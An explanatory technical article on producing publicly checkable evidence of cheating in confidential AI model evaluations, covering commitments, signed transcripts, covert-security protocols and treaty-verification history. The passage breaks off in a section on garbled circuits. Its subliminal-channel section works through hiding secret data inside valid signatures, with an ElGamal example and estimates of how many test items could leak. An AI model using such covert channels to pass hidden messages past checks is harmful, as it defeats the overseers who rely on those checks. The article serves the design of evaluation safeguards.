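# Publicly Verifiable Proofs of Cheating in Confidential AI Evaluations

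## The dispute, the parties and what a proof of cheating must show

A confidential AI evaluation tests a model without revealing the developer's weights to the evaluator or the evaluator's test items to the developer. The weights are the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model. Cryptographic software or protected hardware runs the model on the test items and releases only a score. This keeps the weights from a competitor or a foreign state, and the test items from a company that could train a model to answer them.

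Suppose the evaluator discovers that the developer cheated, and its log of the session contains a message that no honest developer would have sent. It takes the log to an adjudicator, an outside body that rules on the accusation but is not allowed to see the weights or the test items. The evaluator saw the message arrive, but the adjudicator has only the log, which the evaluator could have written itself. Asharov and Orlandi (2012), in *Calling out Cheaters*, describe the same problem with two parties, Alice and Bob. Bob can always invent a transcript that looks like a real exchange with a cheating Alice, so Alice loses her reputation only with Bob. They think the problem is worst when the parties are unequal, as when a citizen runs a protocol with a powerful company and afterwards has no evidence to show a court. A small testing institute that accuses a large AI company is in much the same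 position, and so is a developer that accuses a government evaluator of changing the questions.

### Where the demand comes from

Much of the interest in such evidence comes from work on international agreements. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argue that whether an AI agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether each state can tell that the others comply. They call the side that demonstrates its compliance the Prover and the side that checks it the Verifier. States believe that the openness needed to demonstrate compliance makes them less secure, a problem they call the transparency-security tradeoff. They estimate that states could not verify rules about the computations inside data centers today, but could after five years of serious effort.

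Each side has to keep secrets from the other. A test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, as Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification*, and a Prover that knows the questions beforehand can prepare a model that passes them but still defies their intent. He reports a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, with the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic, in which the organizations inspected one another's code and then ran it on private data from several of them. MIRI's *Summary* was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2026 to explain its earlier study of treaty verification. It considers countries that evaluate each other's models, where one obvious way to cheat would be to substitute a weaker model for the test.

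Laboratories have commercial reasons as well. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting that the research organization FAR.AI held with the Center for AI Safety, singles out the problem of proving which version of a model is running. Such a proof would let a customer or auditor tell whether the model in service is the one that evaluators tested, and would give the developer some protection against tampering by its own staff. Anthropic has publicly committed to a prototype that ties a model's outputs to a specific set of weights.

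These publications mostly describe how a Prover satisfies a Verifier. A Verifier that finds a violation must then persuade someone who was not there, and most of the literature on this separate problem comes from cryptography.

### One evaluation and five ways to cheat in it

In a single evaluation, the developer publishes a commitment to its weights before the session. The commitment is a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them, so the developer cannot later claim to have meant other weights. The evaluator has 1,000 secret test items and commits to all of them with one string. Both sides agree on the test program, which is the code that gives each item to the model, grades the answer and adds up the marks. The session produces a score, say 620 out of 1,000, and one party reports it to whoever ordered the test.

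At least five things can go wrong.

1. The developer swaps the model. It commits to the weights of the system it sells and runs a weaker one, because the test looks for dangerous abilities.
2. The evaluator changes the test items. It commits to one set of 1,000 and puts another to the model, perhaps a set chosen to make a rival's product look bad.
3. One party misreports the score. The program put out 620, and the report gives 540.
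4. One party signs conflicting statements. The developer, for instance, signs one commitment to its weights for the evaluator and a different one for the adjudicator.
5. One party deviates from the protocol to read the other's secret. An evaluator might send malformed messages whose answers give away parts of the weights, and a developer might do the same to get at the items.

These violations require very different evidence. Two conflicting signed statements are enough to prove cheating, and neither has to contain a secret. Proving that a score was misreported requires something that ties the true score to the session. Proving that a model was swapped requires the weights that actually ran, which only the accused developer has. Changed test items pose the same problem with the roles reversed, because the developer is now the accuser and has never seen the items.

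### Commitments, signatures and protected computation

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte string. The same file always gives the same string, and any change to the file gives an unrelated string. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 string, or to work back from a string to an unknown file. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) specifies SHA-256 and related functions in its standard FIPS 180-4 and approves them for protecting sensitive but unclassified federal information.

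A bare hash falls short of a commitment because, if the hidden value comes from a short list, anyone can find it by hashing every entry and looking for the match. OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *Selective Disclosure Mechanics*, a guide for developers of digital credentials, gives the example of an age between 18 and 100, which takes at most 83 attempts to find. Test items are longer than ages, but a developer that suspected the evaluator of borrowing from published question banks could hash the questions in those banks. To prevent such guessing, the committing party hashes the value together with a random string called a salt. It later opens the commitment by revealing both, and anyone can recompute the hash. *RFC 9901*, a 2025 standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force, uses salts this way so that the holder of a signed credential can disclose one entry and keep the others hidden.

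The evaluator could publish 1,000 separate commitments, one for each item. A Merkle tree reduces them to one. The evaluator hashes each salted item to make a leaf, hashes the leaves in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains, the root. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *RFC 9162*, a specification for public logs of website certificates, give an exact rule:

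- leaf = HASH(0x00 ‖ item)
- node = HASH(0x01 ‖ left child ‖ right child)

The sign ‖ means that one string follows the other. The different first bytes prevent anyone from passing off an inner node as a leaf.

To open one item, the evaluator reveals the item, its salt and the neighboring hashes on the way up to the root, while the other items stay hidden. Laurie and colleagues work through a tree with seven leaves, d0 to d6. Opening d3 takes three hashes: the hash of d2, the hash that covers d0 and d1, and the hash that covers d4, d5 and d6. Whoever checks the opening combines these with the hash of d3, one level at a time, and compares the result with the published root. Doubling the number of items adds one hash. For 1,000 items, the evaluator needs at most 10 hashes, because 2 to the tenth power is 1,024. At 32 bytes each, 10 hashes take up 320 bytes.

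Commitments fix values but do not identify who made them, so the parties also need digital signatures. A signer signs with a secret key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. NIST notes in its signature standard, FIPS 204, that a recipient can use a signature as evidence to a third party that the claimed signatory made it, a property called non-repudiation. The signature is evidence of who signed a score, but not that the score is true.

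An adjudicator must also know which party each key belongs to. Asharov and Orlandi hold that no solution exists unless outsiders can identify the parties, and they assume a key registry, a public list that links each party to its public key. Relying on a registry makes it a target, however. Laurie and colleagues warn that a misbehaving log can show different clients inconsistent views, and a key registry could do the same. If it gave the evaluator one key for the developer and the adjudicator another, the developer's signatures would be useless as evidence. McMillion and Linker (2026) observe in *Key Transparency Protocol*, a draft internet standard, that distributing users' keys securely for encrypted communication has received relatively little attention. Two states or a handful of companies have an easier task than a messaging service with millions of users, since they can deposit their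 keys with the adjudicator in person before the evaluation.

The test itself still has to be run, and one way is with secure two-party computation, the two-party case of secure multiparty computation (MPC). Each party supplies a private input, the two exchange messages, and each learns only its prescribed output. According to *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing*, a survey of 37 schemes by Bontekoe, Karastoyanova and Turkmen (2023), any such protocol should at least keep inputs private, produce a correct result, and prevent either party from choosing its input based on the other's.

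The technique does not control which input a party chooses. A developer that enters the weights of a weaker model and then follows every step breaks the agreement without breaking any rule of the computation. The protocol can catch a swapped model only if the parties add a check that the weights entered match the weights committed. Agrawal, Gascón and colleagues (2021) construct such checks in *MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security*, for the case where one party commits to a value and the other wants assurance that the same value went into the computation.

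A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover who holds a witness, the secret data that makes a statement true, show that the statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could in principle use one to prove that the weights behind its commitment give a certain answer to a certain question. Older kinds of zero-knowledge proof require the prover and verifier to exchange messages. Bontekoe and colleagues describe a standard method for turning such an exchange into a single file that anyone can check, which is the form an adjudicator needs.

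Another possibility is a secure enclave, a region of a processor whose contents the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. The hardware can sign a report of which code runs inside, but users have to trust the manufacturer. *AViD Workshop 2026* adds that current enclaves typically give only limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, and MIRI doubts that existing AI chips would withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

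### How badly a party is willing to behave

Cryptographers design protocols against a specified kind of adversary. A semi-honest adversary follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A malicious adversary may deviate from the protocol in any way. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2009) placed a third kind between these, the covert adversary, which is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. They thought this model accurately described many business, financial, political and diplomatic settings, where nobody can assume honesty but companies and institutions cannot risk the embarrassment of being caught. They also had a practical motive, because protocols against semi-honest parties were fast but gave weak guarantees, while very few protocols against malicious parties were efficient enough to use.

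A covert protocol has a deterrence factor ε, which is above 0 and at most 1. If a party's strategy could succeed in cheating with probability p, the honest side detects it with probability at least ε × p. With ε = 1/2, a cheater may go undetected half the time, and may then read the other side's entire secret. The guarantee therefore depends on how much the cheater fears detection, and Aumann and Lindell say that some parties will weigh the risk against what they could gain.

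Asharov and Orlandi put that weighing into a formula, which also shows why proof to outsiders matters. Let H be what a party gains from honest behavior, C what it gains from cheating undetected, and F what it gets when the other side detects the attempt. Honesty pays better as long as

ε > (C − H) / (C − F).

In an invented example, H is 0 and C is 1. If only the other party learns of the cheating, F might be −1, and the protocol must detect more than half of all attempts to deter cheating. If the victim can prove it to the world, F might be −9, and the protocol needs to detect only more than a tenth. A larger prize raises the required detection rate. If C is 90 and public disgrace still puts F at −9, the protocol must detect more than 90 percent of attempts. The weights of a frontier model may well be such a prize, because a thief needs to steal them only once.

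### What the certificate has to achieve

Asharov and Orlandi call the victim's evidence a certificate. Anyone can use it to verify, without further questions to either side, that a named party broke the protocol. Their definition of publicly verifiable covert security formalizes three requirements for the certificate. Accountability requires that whenever an honest party detects cheating, the adjudicator must accept its certificate. Defamation-freeness requires that nobody can produce a valid certificate against an honest party, except with negligible probability. The certificate must also reveal nothing about the honest party's secret, even to the cheater, who will read it and can combine it with all the messages from the session.

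Asharov and Orlandi show with small examples that it is not enough for both sides to sign every message, and their examples also apply to the evaluation of 1,000 items.

Accountability can fail if a cheating developer disconnects before it is caught. Suppose the developer prepares two sealed copies of its part of the computation, one of them rigged, and the evaluator chooses which to open for inspection. The developer opens the sound copy if asked, but disconnects if the evaluator picks the rigged one. Nobody can forge anything and no secret leaks, but the evaluator has only a signed record that ends in an unanswered request, and a network failure would have left the same record. Asharov and Orlandi solve this with a method from Aumann and Lindell. The developer must submit its answers to both possible choices through an oblivious transfer, a protocol in which the evaluator receives one answer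 and the developer does not learn which. The developer then has to decide whether to risk cheating before it can know whether it will be caught.

An evaluator may be unable to prove cheating without revealing its test items, even when its evidence is sound. Suppose the evaluator encrypts the items under its own key, using a scheme that allows computation on encrypted data. Later it uses the same key to encrypt a random challenge that checks the developer's work. The developer computes its reply without being able to read the challenge, and signs everything. The evaluator decrypts the reply and finds that the developer cheated. To convince the adjudicator, it must publish its secret key, which also lets the developer decrypt all 1,000 test items. A developer that foresaw this might cheat in the hope of being caught. Aumann and Lindell similarly remark that the law would deter bank robbers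 less if they could keep the money after their arrest.

The evaluator could avoid that loss by encrypting the challenge under a separate key, so that publishing this key exposes only the challenge. Defamation-freeness may still fail. Asharov and Orlandi warn that a dishonest accuser might be able to compute a false secret key under which a proper signed reply decrypts to an improper one. The published key would appear to work and the developer's signature on the encrypted reply would be genuine, so the adjudicator would convict an innocent party. Signatures alone do not prevent this, because the fraud lies in how the evaluator decrypts the reply.

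The formal requirements are stricter about false accusations than about undetected cheating. A covert protocol can miss half of all cheating and still meet its definition, but the chance of a false certificate against an honest party must be negligible. This guarantee covers only honest parties, so it does not protect a developer that broke one rule from a forged charge of breaking another. It also does not protect a developer whose signing key a spy has copied.

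## Signed transcripts and what they prove to a third party

In the early 1970s Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, worked on a similar dispute. The United States wanted to read seismic sensors in boreholes in the Soviet Union, to check that the Soviets obeyed a proposed ban on nuclear tests. *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* (Simmons, 1988) calls the country where the sensors are the host and the country that reads them the monitor. The monitor had to be sure that the host had not altered the data. The host had to be able to read everything that left the borehole, because otherwise the monitor could have sent out information that the treaty did not cover. If the sensors recorded a test, the monitor might also want to convince third parties of it, such as the United Nations or NATO.

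### Why a shared key fails before an arbiter

With the cryptography of the time, sender and receiver had to share a secret key. The sender used it to compute a short string, now called a message authentication code, from the message and attached it. The receiver repeated the computation and compared the results. Simmons and two colleagues built a compromise on this principle in 1972. The data traveled unencrypted with a short encrypted code attached, and the monitor gave the host the key soon afterwards so that the host could check that the code hid nothing. By changing keys often, the monitor could limit the time the host had to trust it to little more than the delay of a two-way satellite link.

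Such a code protects the sender and receiver against outsiders but is no use to an arbiter, because anyone who can check it can also produce it. The receiver can forge a message from the sender, and the sender can disown a real message by saying the receiver could have written it. If the developer and the evaluator authenticated their messages with a shared key, a valid code in the evaluator's log would show only that one of the two had written the message. Simmons mentions a partial defense from military practice, in which each side held a sealed packet containing a random string to attach to a message. An unopened packet was good evidence that its holder had not used the string.

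Public-key cryptography, which became known a few years later, separates the ability to sign from the ability to check. The monitor could put a secret signing key in the borehole, in a package that erased the key if anyone tampered with it, and give the checking key to the host and to third parties. The host could then hold each message in a buffer while reading it, but could not forge one.

The monitor could still forge records, because it had built the package and knew the key. The host could therefore dismiss any incriminating record as the monitor's invention. As Simmons points out, this does not matter if the monitor intends to respond alone, for example by leaving the treaty, but it does if the monitor has to persuade anyone else. Similarly, in an AI evaluation, a developer's signature is evidence against the developer only if the evaluator does not know the signing key. A test device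 that the evaluator builds and installs at the developer's site therefore cannot produce such evidence by itself.

### Chained signatures and codes with an arbiter

Simmons's remedy for the seismic sensors was to send the data through several signing devices in a row. The host, the monitor and the arbiter each build a device and keep its secret key to themselves, but all three share the keys for checking signatures. A forger would need every secret key. Simmons and his colleagues had also considered combining contributions from all three parties into one key, but rejected this because each party would have had to trust equipment it had not built.

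The chain also guards against a party disowning its own signature. A host facing an incriminating record could publish its secret key and claim that anyone might have signed the record. With three devices in the chain, this would expose only one of three keys, and the record would still stand. If the host and the arbiter conspire, the monitor still knows that the data are genuine but can no longer persuade others. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Simmons called the result a complete technical solution, assuming that the sensors worked and that the parties could cheat only by manipulating the data.

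The treaty scheme keeps no data secret from anyone, whereas an AI evaluation has to hide the weights and test items from the adjudicator. The adjudicator could still add its signature to a hash of each message. This would establish when the message existed and what it contained, without revealing the content.

*A Cartesian Product Construction for Unconditionally Secure Authentication Codes that Permit Arbitration* (Simmons, 1990) describes a scheme whose protection does not depend on how much computing power a cheater has. In its smallest example, the sender reports the result of a coin toss with one of eight messages. Messages 1 to 4 mean heads, and 5 to 8 mean tails.

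1. The receiver secretly chooses two messages of each kind that it will accept, say 1 and 2 for heads and 5 and 6 for tails, and tells only the arbiter.
2. The arbiter picks one from each pair, say 2 and 5, and tells only the sender.
3. The sender uses 2 for heads and 5 for tails. In a dispute, the arbiter certifies only these two.

An outsider who invents a message has an even chance of picking one of the four that the receiver accepts. A receiver that wants to attribute "tails" to the sender does not know whether the arbiter chose 5 or 6, so it guesses right half the time. A sender that wants to disown its message must send one that the receiver accepts but the arbiter will not certify. It knows from the list of permitted pairs that the partner of 2 is either 1 or 4, so it succeeds half the time.

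Larger codes reduce these chances. For a cheating probability of 1/k, Simmons's construction needs k² messages for every statement that the sender might make. Holding every cheater's chance to about one in a million makes each message only some 40 bits longer than the statement alone. However, the arbiter knows all the secrets and could deceive either side without risk. Simmons says that with his codes the sender and receiver no longer need to trust each other, but both must trust the arbiter unconditionally. Brickell and Stinson devised a version with several arbiters that avoids this, but the parties have to exchange far more secret material beforehand. A digital signature relies on an unproven assumption about what is hard to compute, but anyone can check it, including a judge chosen after the parties signed.

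### What the test-ban network uses

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, negotiated in the 1990s, needed monitoring data that would convince many governments. With shared keys, any government that could check the data could also have forged them. Draelos's 1996 Sandia report, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended public-key authentication for treaties with many members and advised the negotiators to use it at all critical stations. Craft's *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System* proposed a system for issuing and certifying the keys, similar to the systems in commercial use.

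The network now follows this approach, as Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes. Each station creates its key pair inside a security token and sends the public key to a certificate authority. The station signs its data with ECDSA, a widely used elliptic-curve signature algorithm, and a SHA-2 hash function. The data center in Vienna and the national data centers check the signatures, and the Vienna center excludes data with a failed signature from event detection. Commands to the stations also need signatures.

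According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 293 stations were certified at the end of 2025, although the treaty has not entered into force. The organization still trains station staff to generate key pairs and install certificates, according to *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*, its announcement of an April 2026 course. The announcement does not name an algorithm. *Standard Station Interface (SSI) software* (2019), a CTBTO conference poster, describes the stations' software as still using ECDSA.

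There is a working international precedent for signed evidence that many mutually suspicious states can check. It is simpler than an AI evaluation, because a monitoring station only reports what it measured, while a developer and an evaluator respond to each other's messages and each has information to keep secret.

### The format of a usable signed message

A signature covers only the string that the signer signed. If the developer signs the bare text "620", the evaluator can attach it to any evaluation it likes. Simmons had the seismic stations include a station number, the date, a clock reading and a message number with their data. In an exchange between two parties, each signed message should contain at least the following:

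- **Parties:** the public keys of the developer and the evaluator.
- **Session:** a hash of the agreed test program, both sides' commitments and a fresh random string from each side.
- **Position:** the number of the message in the exchange, say 7.
- **Role:** whether the sender acts as developer or as evaluator, and what kind of message it is, say "final score".
- **Previous message:** the hash of message 6.
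- **Content:** a salted hash of the content, which the sender transmits separately.

Leaving out any of these lets a dishonest party misuse a message. Without the parties' keys, the evaluator could pass the developer's message to another evaluator as if the developer had addressed it to that evaluator. Without the role, a message could be misused when two states test each other's models, because each state is the developer in one test and the evaluator in the other.

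Each signature covers a hash of the previous message, so it also acknowledges that message. When the developer signs message 7, it confirms the content of message 6 and cannot later claim to have answered a different question. Nobody acknowledges the last message of a session, because no message follows it.

Because each signed message contains only a salted hash of its content, either side can show the adjudicator the signed outline of the whole session and reveal the content of a single message. The salt keeps the adjudicator, or anyone else who obtains the outline, from checking guesses about the other messages against their hashes.

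### What two conflicting signatures prove

Suppose the developer signs message 1 of a session, which contains a commitment to the model it sells, and sends it to the evaluator. It gives the adjudicator a different signed message 1 for the same session, with a commitment to a weaker model. The evaluator obtains a copy of the second message and presents both to the adjudicator. The adjudicator checks that both signatures are valid under the developer's registered key, that the messages have the same session and position, and that their contents differ.

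Two different messages signed for the same position are enough to convict the developer of signing conflicting statements, because an honest developer signs only one message for each position and nobody else can sign in its name without its key. The evidence is two short messages and their signatures, less than a kilobyte or so, and reveals nothing about the weights. The adjudicator does not have to rerun anything or question anyone. However, the evidence does not show which of the two models ran in the test, or whether either did.

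The proof depends on the session and position fields. Without them, the developer could claim to have entered two models in two evaluations, which is legal. The fields also create a risk for honest parties. If a computer crashes after sending message 7 and restarts from an old backup, it may sign a different message 7 and so produce a valid proof against its owner. To prevent this, the software has to store each message permanently before signing it.

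Conflicting signatures can also expose a misreported score if both parties signed the true one. If the developer signed 620 as the session's final score and later signs a report of 540 for the same session, the two statements contradict each other. If it only ever signed 540, there is no contradiction. The body that ordered the test can help by refusing any report without both parties' signatures on the final score, although both parties could still agree on a false number.

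### What a valid signature leaves open

*Authentication in Arms Control* (Tolk, 2015) distinguishes two meanings of "authentication" in that field. One is confidence that the monitoring equipment reports accurately. The other is assurance that the data came from that equipment, in the right period, and that nobody changed them afterwards. Signatures provide only the second. If someone shields a seismometer from the ground, it will still sign its data, but the data will not show the ground's motion. The test-ban network guards against this with locked vaults that report intrusions, and by comparing each station's signals with those of the others. A confidential AI evaluation usually has no independent measurements to compare. When a developer signs a statement that a model answered question 412 with "B", only a proof about the computation or a second run can show that it did.

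Signatures also cannot prove that a party never sent a message. If an evaluator complains that message 8 never came, the developer can reply that it sent the message and the evaluator deleted it. A complete hash chain rules out gaps in the middle of a session, because message 9 contains the hash of message 8, but it cannot rule out that messages are missing from the end.

A signature also does not show who controlled the key. The digitizers at some monitoring stations sign with a hardware component, and Guralp Systems' *CD1.1 User Manual* explains that this lets the receiver verify which digitizer the data came from. The signature identifies the device, but anyone who can give the device commands can obtain its signature, even though keeping the key in hardware makes it harder to copy. A cheating developer may also claim afterward that someone had stolen its key, and may even leak the key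 to make the claim credible.

A dated record is the most practical defense against a leaked key. If both parties deposit the latest hash of the session with the adjudicator every hour, a key that leaks in October cannot cast doubt on messages whose hashes the adjudicator received in September. Each deposit is 32 bytes and reveals nothing if the contents are salted. Deposits also help if code-breaking improves. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break ECDSA, so a signature that first surfaces 20 years from now may be worth little, but one whose hash the adjudicator has held since 2026 would still be good evidence. Deposits do not help if the key was stolen before the session began.

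### Why it is not enough to sign everything

A party that intends to cheat can stop before it signs the message that would prove it cheated. In Asharov and Orlandi's example, the developer disconnects rather than open a rigged copy. A stricter rule about signing does not solve this, because someone always has to sign first, and the other side can then decide whether to continue.

The adjudicator can narrow this gap if it is available during the session. If the developer stops responding, the evaluator sends its last request to the adjudicator, which forwards it and sets a deadline. The adjudicator can then observe the silence directly, and the developer can no longer blame the evaluator's network connection. Under the rules, a party that misses the deadline might forfeit the evaluation. But letting the adjudicator find that party guilty of cheating would be dangerous, since power cuts and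 failed machines also cause silence, and a hostile state could cause them deliberately. A forfeit may be enough punishment for a company that needs a passing score to sell its product, but it won't matter to a developer that has already stolen the test items.

The transcript can also reveal too much. If the violation is visible in the outline of the session, as with two conflicting commitments, the victim can protect itself by showing only the outline. But if the developer sent a malformed reply whose fault appears only after the evaluator decrypts it, the evaluator must give the adjudicator the means to decrypt it, which may expose the test items. Protocols that deliver signed messages through oblivious transfer avoid both the early exit and this exposure, but they have to be designed that way from the start.

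### Secrets hidden in signatures

Signatures can leak secrets. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, traces the idea to treaty verification, where he first conceived it as a way to cheat in a system meant to let the host read everything. Suppose that two signing keys match the same checking key. A message passes the host's check whichever key the device used to sign it. The monitor, who knows both signing keys, can tell which one the device used and reads this as a 0 or a 1. The message contains nothing suspicious because the information lies in the choice between two valid signatures. Simmons calls this a subliminal channel.

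In *The history of subliminal channels*, Simmons (1998) connects the discovery with a protocol that the United States considered in 1978. It would have let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The Soviet Union needed signatures that the United States could not forge. Simmons realized that such signatures could also carry hidden information that might have given away the missiles' locations, since ten bits are enough to identify any one of 1,000 silos.

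Some details of this story are doubtful. In a 2018 post on ScienceBlogs, Klaus Schmeh could find no source for it except Simmons, who wrote about 20 years after the events and included drawings from notes he no longer understood. A reader objected that the SALT II arms treaty did not limit Minuteman missiles in the way the story describes, and Schmeh thinks Simmons may have confused the Minuteman with the later MX missile. According to Schmeh, Simmons said the government dropped the plan because of its cost, not because of the flaw. None of this affects the mathematics, and Simmons had described the general connection with treaty verification in print by 1985.

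The channel is easiest to see in a signature scheme by ElGamal that Simmons analyzed. Everyone knows a large prime p and a number w. The signer has a secret key u and publishes k = wᵘ mod p, where "mod p" means the remainder after division by p. To sign a message m, the signer chooses a random number r, computes

x = wʳ mod p,

and finds y such that

m = ux + ry mod (p − 1).

The signature is the pair (x, y), and anyone can check that wᵐ and kˣxʸ leave the same remainder when divided by p. A dishonest signer uses the hidden message in place of the random number r. A receiver who knows u can recover the message by solving the second equation for r.

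For example, let p = 23, w = 5 and u = 6, which gives k = 8. To sign the message 9 and hide the number 7, the signer computes x = 5⁷ mod 23 = 17 and finds y = 15. The signature passes the check because both sides equal 11 mod 23. A receiver who knows u computes r = (9 − 6 × 17) / 15 mod 22 and gets 7. Dividing by 15 here means multiplying by 3, because 15 × 3 = 1 mod 22. To anyone else, 17 and 15 look like an ordinary signature.

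ECDSA also uses a fresh random number for every signature. According to *Subliminal Channels in the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)* (1993), the subliminal channel in DSA, the older relative of ECDSA, can carry as many bits as that random number has. At ECDSA's most common size, this is 256 bits, or 32 bytes.

A party gains nothing by hiding its own secret in its own signatures, because it could simply send the secret by email. The danger comes from a component that sees one party's secret and signs with a key that the other party knows. Suppose the developer supplies the signing software for the protected hardware in which the model meets the test items. The software sees the items, and the developer knows the key. Over a million signatures it could send out

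1,000,000 × 32 bytes = 32 MB.

That is enough for all 1,000 test items if they average no more than 32 kilobytes, or many pages of text. If the items are multiple-choice questions with four options, the full answer key is only 2,000 bits and fits into eight signatures. The weights are much safer, because a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each occupies 200 gigabytes and would need more than six billion signatures.

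A cheater who does not want to share the signing key can have the device generate signatures until the first few bits of one match part of the secret. Each further bit doubles the expected number of attempts, so ten bits take about 1,000. Simmons had conjectured that such a channel must stay narrow whenever the sender does not fully trust the receiver. In *Results concerning the bandwidth of subliminal channels* (1998), he reports that a result from a 1996 workshop forced him to state the conjecture more precisely. A designer should therefore not assume the channel is narrow.

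### Closing the channel

The remedy is a signature scheme whose checking procedure accepts exactly one signature for each message under a given public key. The signer then cannot hide information in the choice of signature. RSA signatures can have this property if the message is prepared in a fixed way and the public key is properly formed. BLS signatures, a more recent scheme based on elliptic curves, also have it.

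Using a signature scheme that is meant to be deterministic does not close the channel. In the popular Ed25519 scheme and some versions of ECDSA, the signer should compute the "random" number from its secret key and the message, so that the same message always gives the same signature. But no one else can tell whether it did, and a manipulated device can use any number and still produce a signature that passes the check. The rule was intended only to protect honest users from faulty random number generators.

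Unique signatures are of little use if the device can make other free choices. A 32-byte salt can hide as much as an ECDSA signature, so a suspect device should not choose its own salts. The device can also signal by delaying a message or failing to answer. Simmons asked whether the capacity of a subliminal channel can ever be zero. For an evaluation, making the channel slow and conspicuous may be enough. A device that has to fail once for every bit would need 2,000 failures to leak a 2,000-bit answer key.

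Signing less often also reduces the possible leak. The parties can collect 1,000 messages in a Merkle tree and sign only the root, which cuts a million signatures to 1,000 and the possible leak from 32 megabytes to 32 kilobytes. However, 32 kilobytes is still more than enough for a multiple-choice answer key. Batching also gives a cheater more opportunity to stop before signing, because the parties sign nothing until the batch of 1,000 messages is complete.

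### Signatures that convince only chosen judges

Anyone can verify an ordinary signature, including journalists and rival governments. A developer might accept the ruling of an agreed adjudicator but still refuse to sign statements about a dangerous capability, because anyone who stole them could prove they were genuine. A designated-verifier signature addresses this concern by proving, in effect, only that either the developer or the adjudicator produced it. The adjudicator knows it did not, so it concludes that the developer did. Nobody else can draw that conclusion, because the adjudicator could have made the signature itself, just as either holder of a shared key could have forged the other's messages.

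Mukhortova and Afonin, in *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data*, consider such signatures for on-site inspections under the test-ban treaty. They suggest a version with several chosen verifiers, so that both the treaty organization's servers and the inspected state can check an inspector's data. For routine data they prefer shared-key codes, which they measured to be faster, and would keep signatures for critical evidence.

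They also propose a "universal" variant, which they describe as turning a designated-verifier signature into an ordinary one. Cryptographers normally use the term for the reverse. In that version, the evaluator would hold an ordinary signature from the developer and convert it into one that convinces only the adjudicator. The adjudicator could not use the converted signature to convince anyone else, but the developer would still have to trust the evaluator with the original.

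The parties have to decide before the evaluation who will judge a dispute. If the developer's signatures designate only the evaluator, they prove no more to a third party than a shared key would. If they designate one adjudicator and the case goes to appeal, the appeal body has to take that adjudicator's word for what the developer signed, unless the signatures also designated the appeal body.

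## How a protocol can produce a certificate of cheating

Adding signatures to an ordinary protocol fails because it wasn't designed to produce evidence. Asharov and Orlandi instead define the evidence together with the protocol. Their definition of publicly verifiable covert (PVC) security covers a two-party protocol and two added algorithms, Blame and Judgement. The victim runs Blame to make a certificate of cheating, and anyone can run Judgement to check it.

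### What the definition requires

Blame takes the victim's whole view of the session (every message it received, its secret input and its random choices) and outputs the certificate. Judgement takes only the certificate and outputs either the identity of the cheater, for example its registered public key, or "none". Neither side has to answer questions, so the victim can send the certificate to a judge or post it on what Asharov and Orlandi call a public "wall of shame".

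Accountability applies when an honest party ends the session by declaring the other party corrupted. In that case

Pr[Judgement(Cert) = the cheater] > 1 − μ(n).

The security parameter n sets the length of the keys. The quantity μ(n) is negligible, which means that as n grows it falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other fraction of that kind. Defamation-freeness covers every attacker with realistic computing power that runs the protocol with an honest party:

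Pr[the attacker makes a Cert* with Judgement(Cert*) = the honest party] < μ(n).

If the honest party merely stops, because a signature is invalid or the connection breaks, the definition promises no certificate.

The remaining condition, simulatability, concerns secrecy and correctness. Cryptographers compare the real protocol with an imaginary one in which the developer gives its weights and the evaluator gives its test items to a trusted party, which computes the score. The real protocol is secure if a program called a simulator, which interacts only with the trusted party, can produce everything an attacker would see in a real session. The attacker then learns nothing from the real messages that it could not have learned from the trusted party.

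Under covert security, the attacker can send the trusted party an instruction to cheat. With probability 1 − ε, the trusted party gives the attacker the honest side's input and lets it choose the result. With probability ε, the trusted party tells the honest side that the other party is corrupted. In one version by Aumann and Lindell, the attacker receives the honest side's input even when caught. Asharov and Orlandi use a stricter version, also from Aumann and Lindell, in which an attacker who is caught learns nothing.

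Aumann and Lindell prove that protocols of this strict kind stay secure inside a larger protocol if they run one after another. Their theorem does not cover protocols that run at the same time, so two states that test each other's models should not rely on it if they run both tests at once.

### Why the cheater receives the certificate

In the definition, an honest party that detects cheating sends the certificate to the cheater, even though the cheater already knows what it did. This forces the certificate to leak nothing, because whatever the cheater receives becomes part of its view, which the simulator must be able to produce. When the trusted party reports a cheater, the simulator receives only that report and has no access to the test items. If it can still produce a certificate that nobody can distinguish from a real one, the real certificate cannot reveal anything about the test items.

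For example, suppose Blame output all the evaluator's records. An adjudicator could repeat every check, so accountability would hold. But the records contain all 1,000 test items, which no simulator could generate, so this version of Blame fails the definition. The definition doesn't need a separate rule about leaks to the adjudicator or the press, because they read the same certificate as the cheater and have fewer messages from the session to combine it with.

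The certificate reveals that a session took place and who is accused. The adjudicator must also know which program the parties agreed to run. If that program spells out the model's design, such as the number and size of its layers, both the evaluator and the adjudicator learn the design, but not the weights.

### Garbled circuits and two ways to abuse them

Asharov and Orlandi build their protocol on garbled circuits, Andrew Yao's method for secure two-party computation. The parties first write the test program as a circuit of logic gates, each of which turns two bits into one. One party, here the developer, chooses two random keys for every wire, one for 0 and one for 1.

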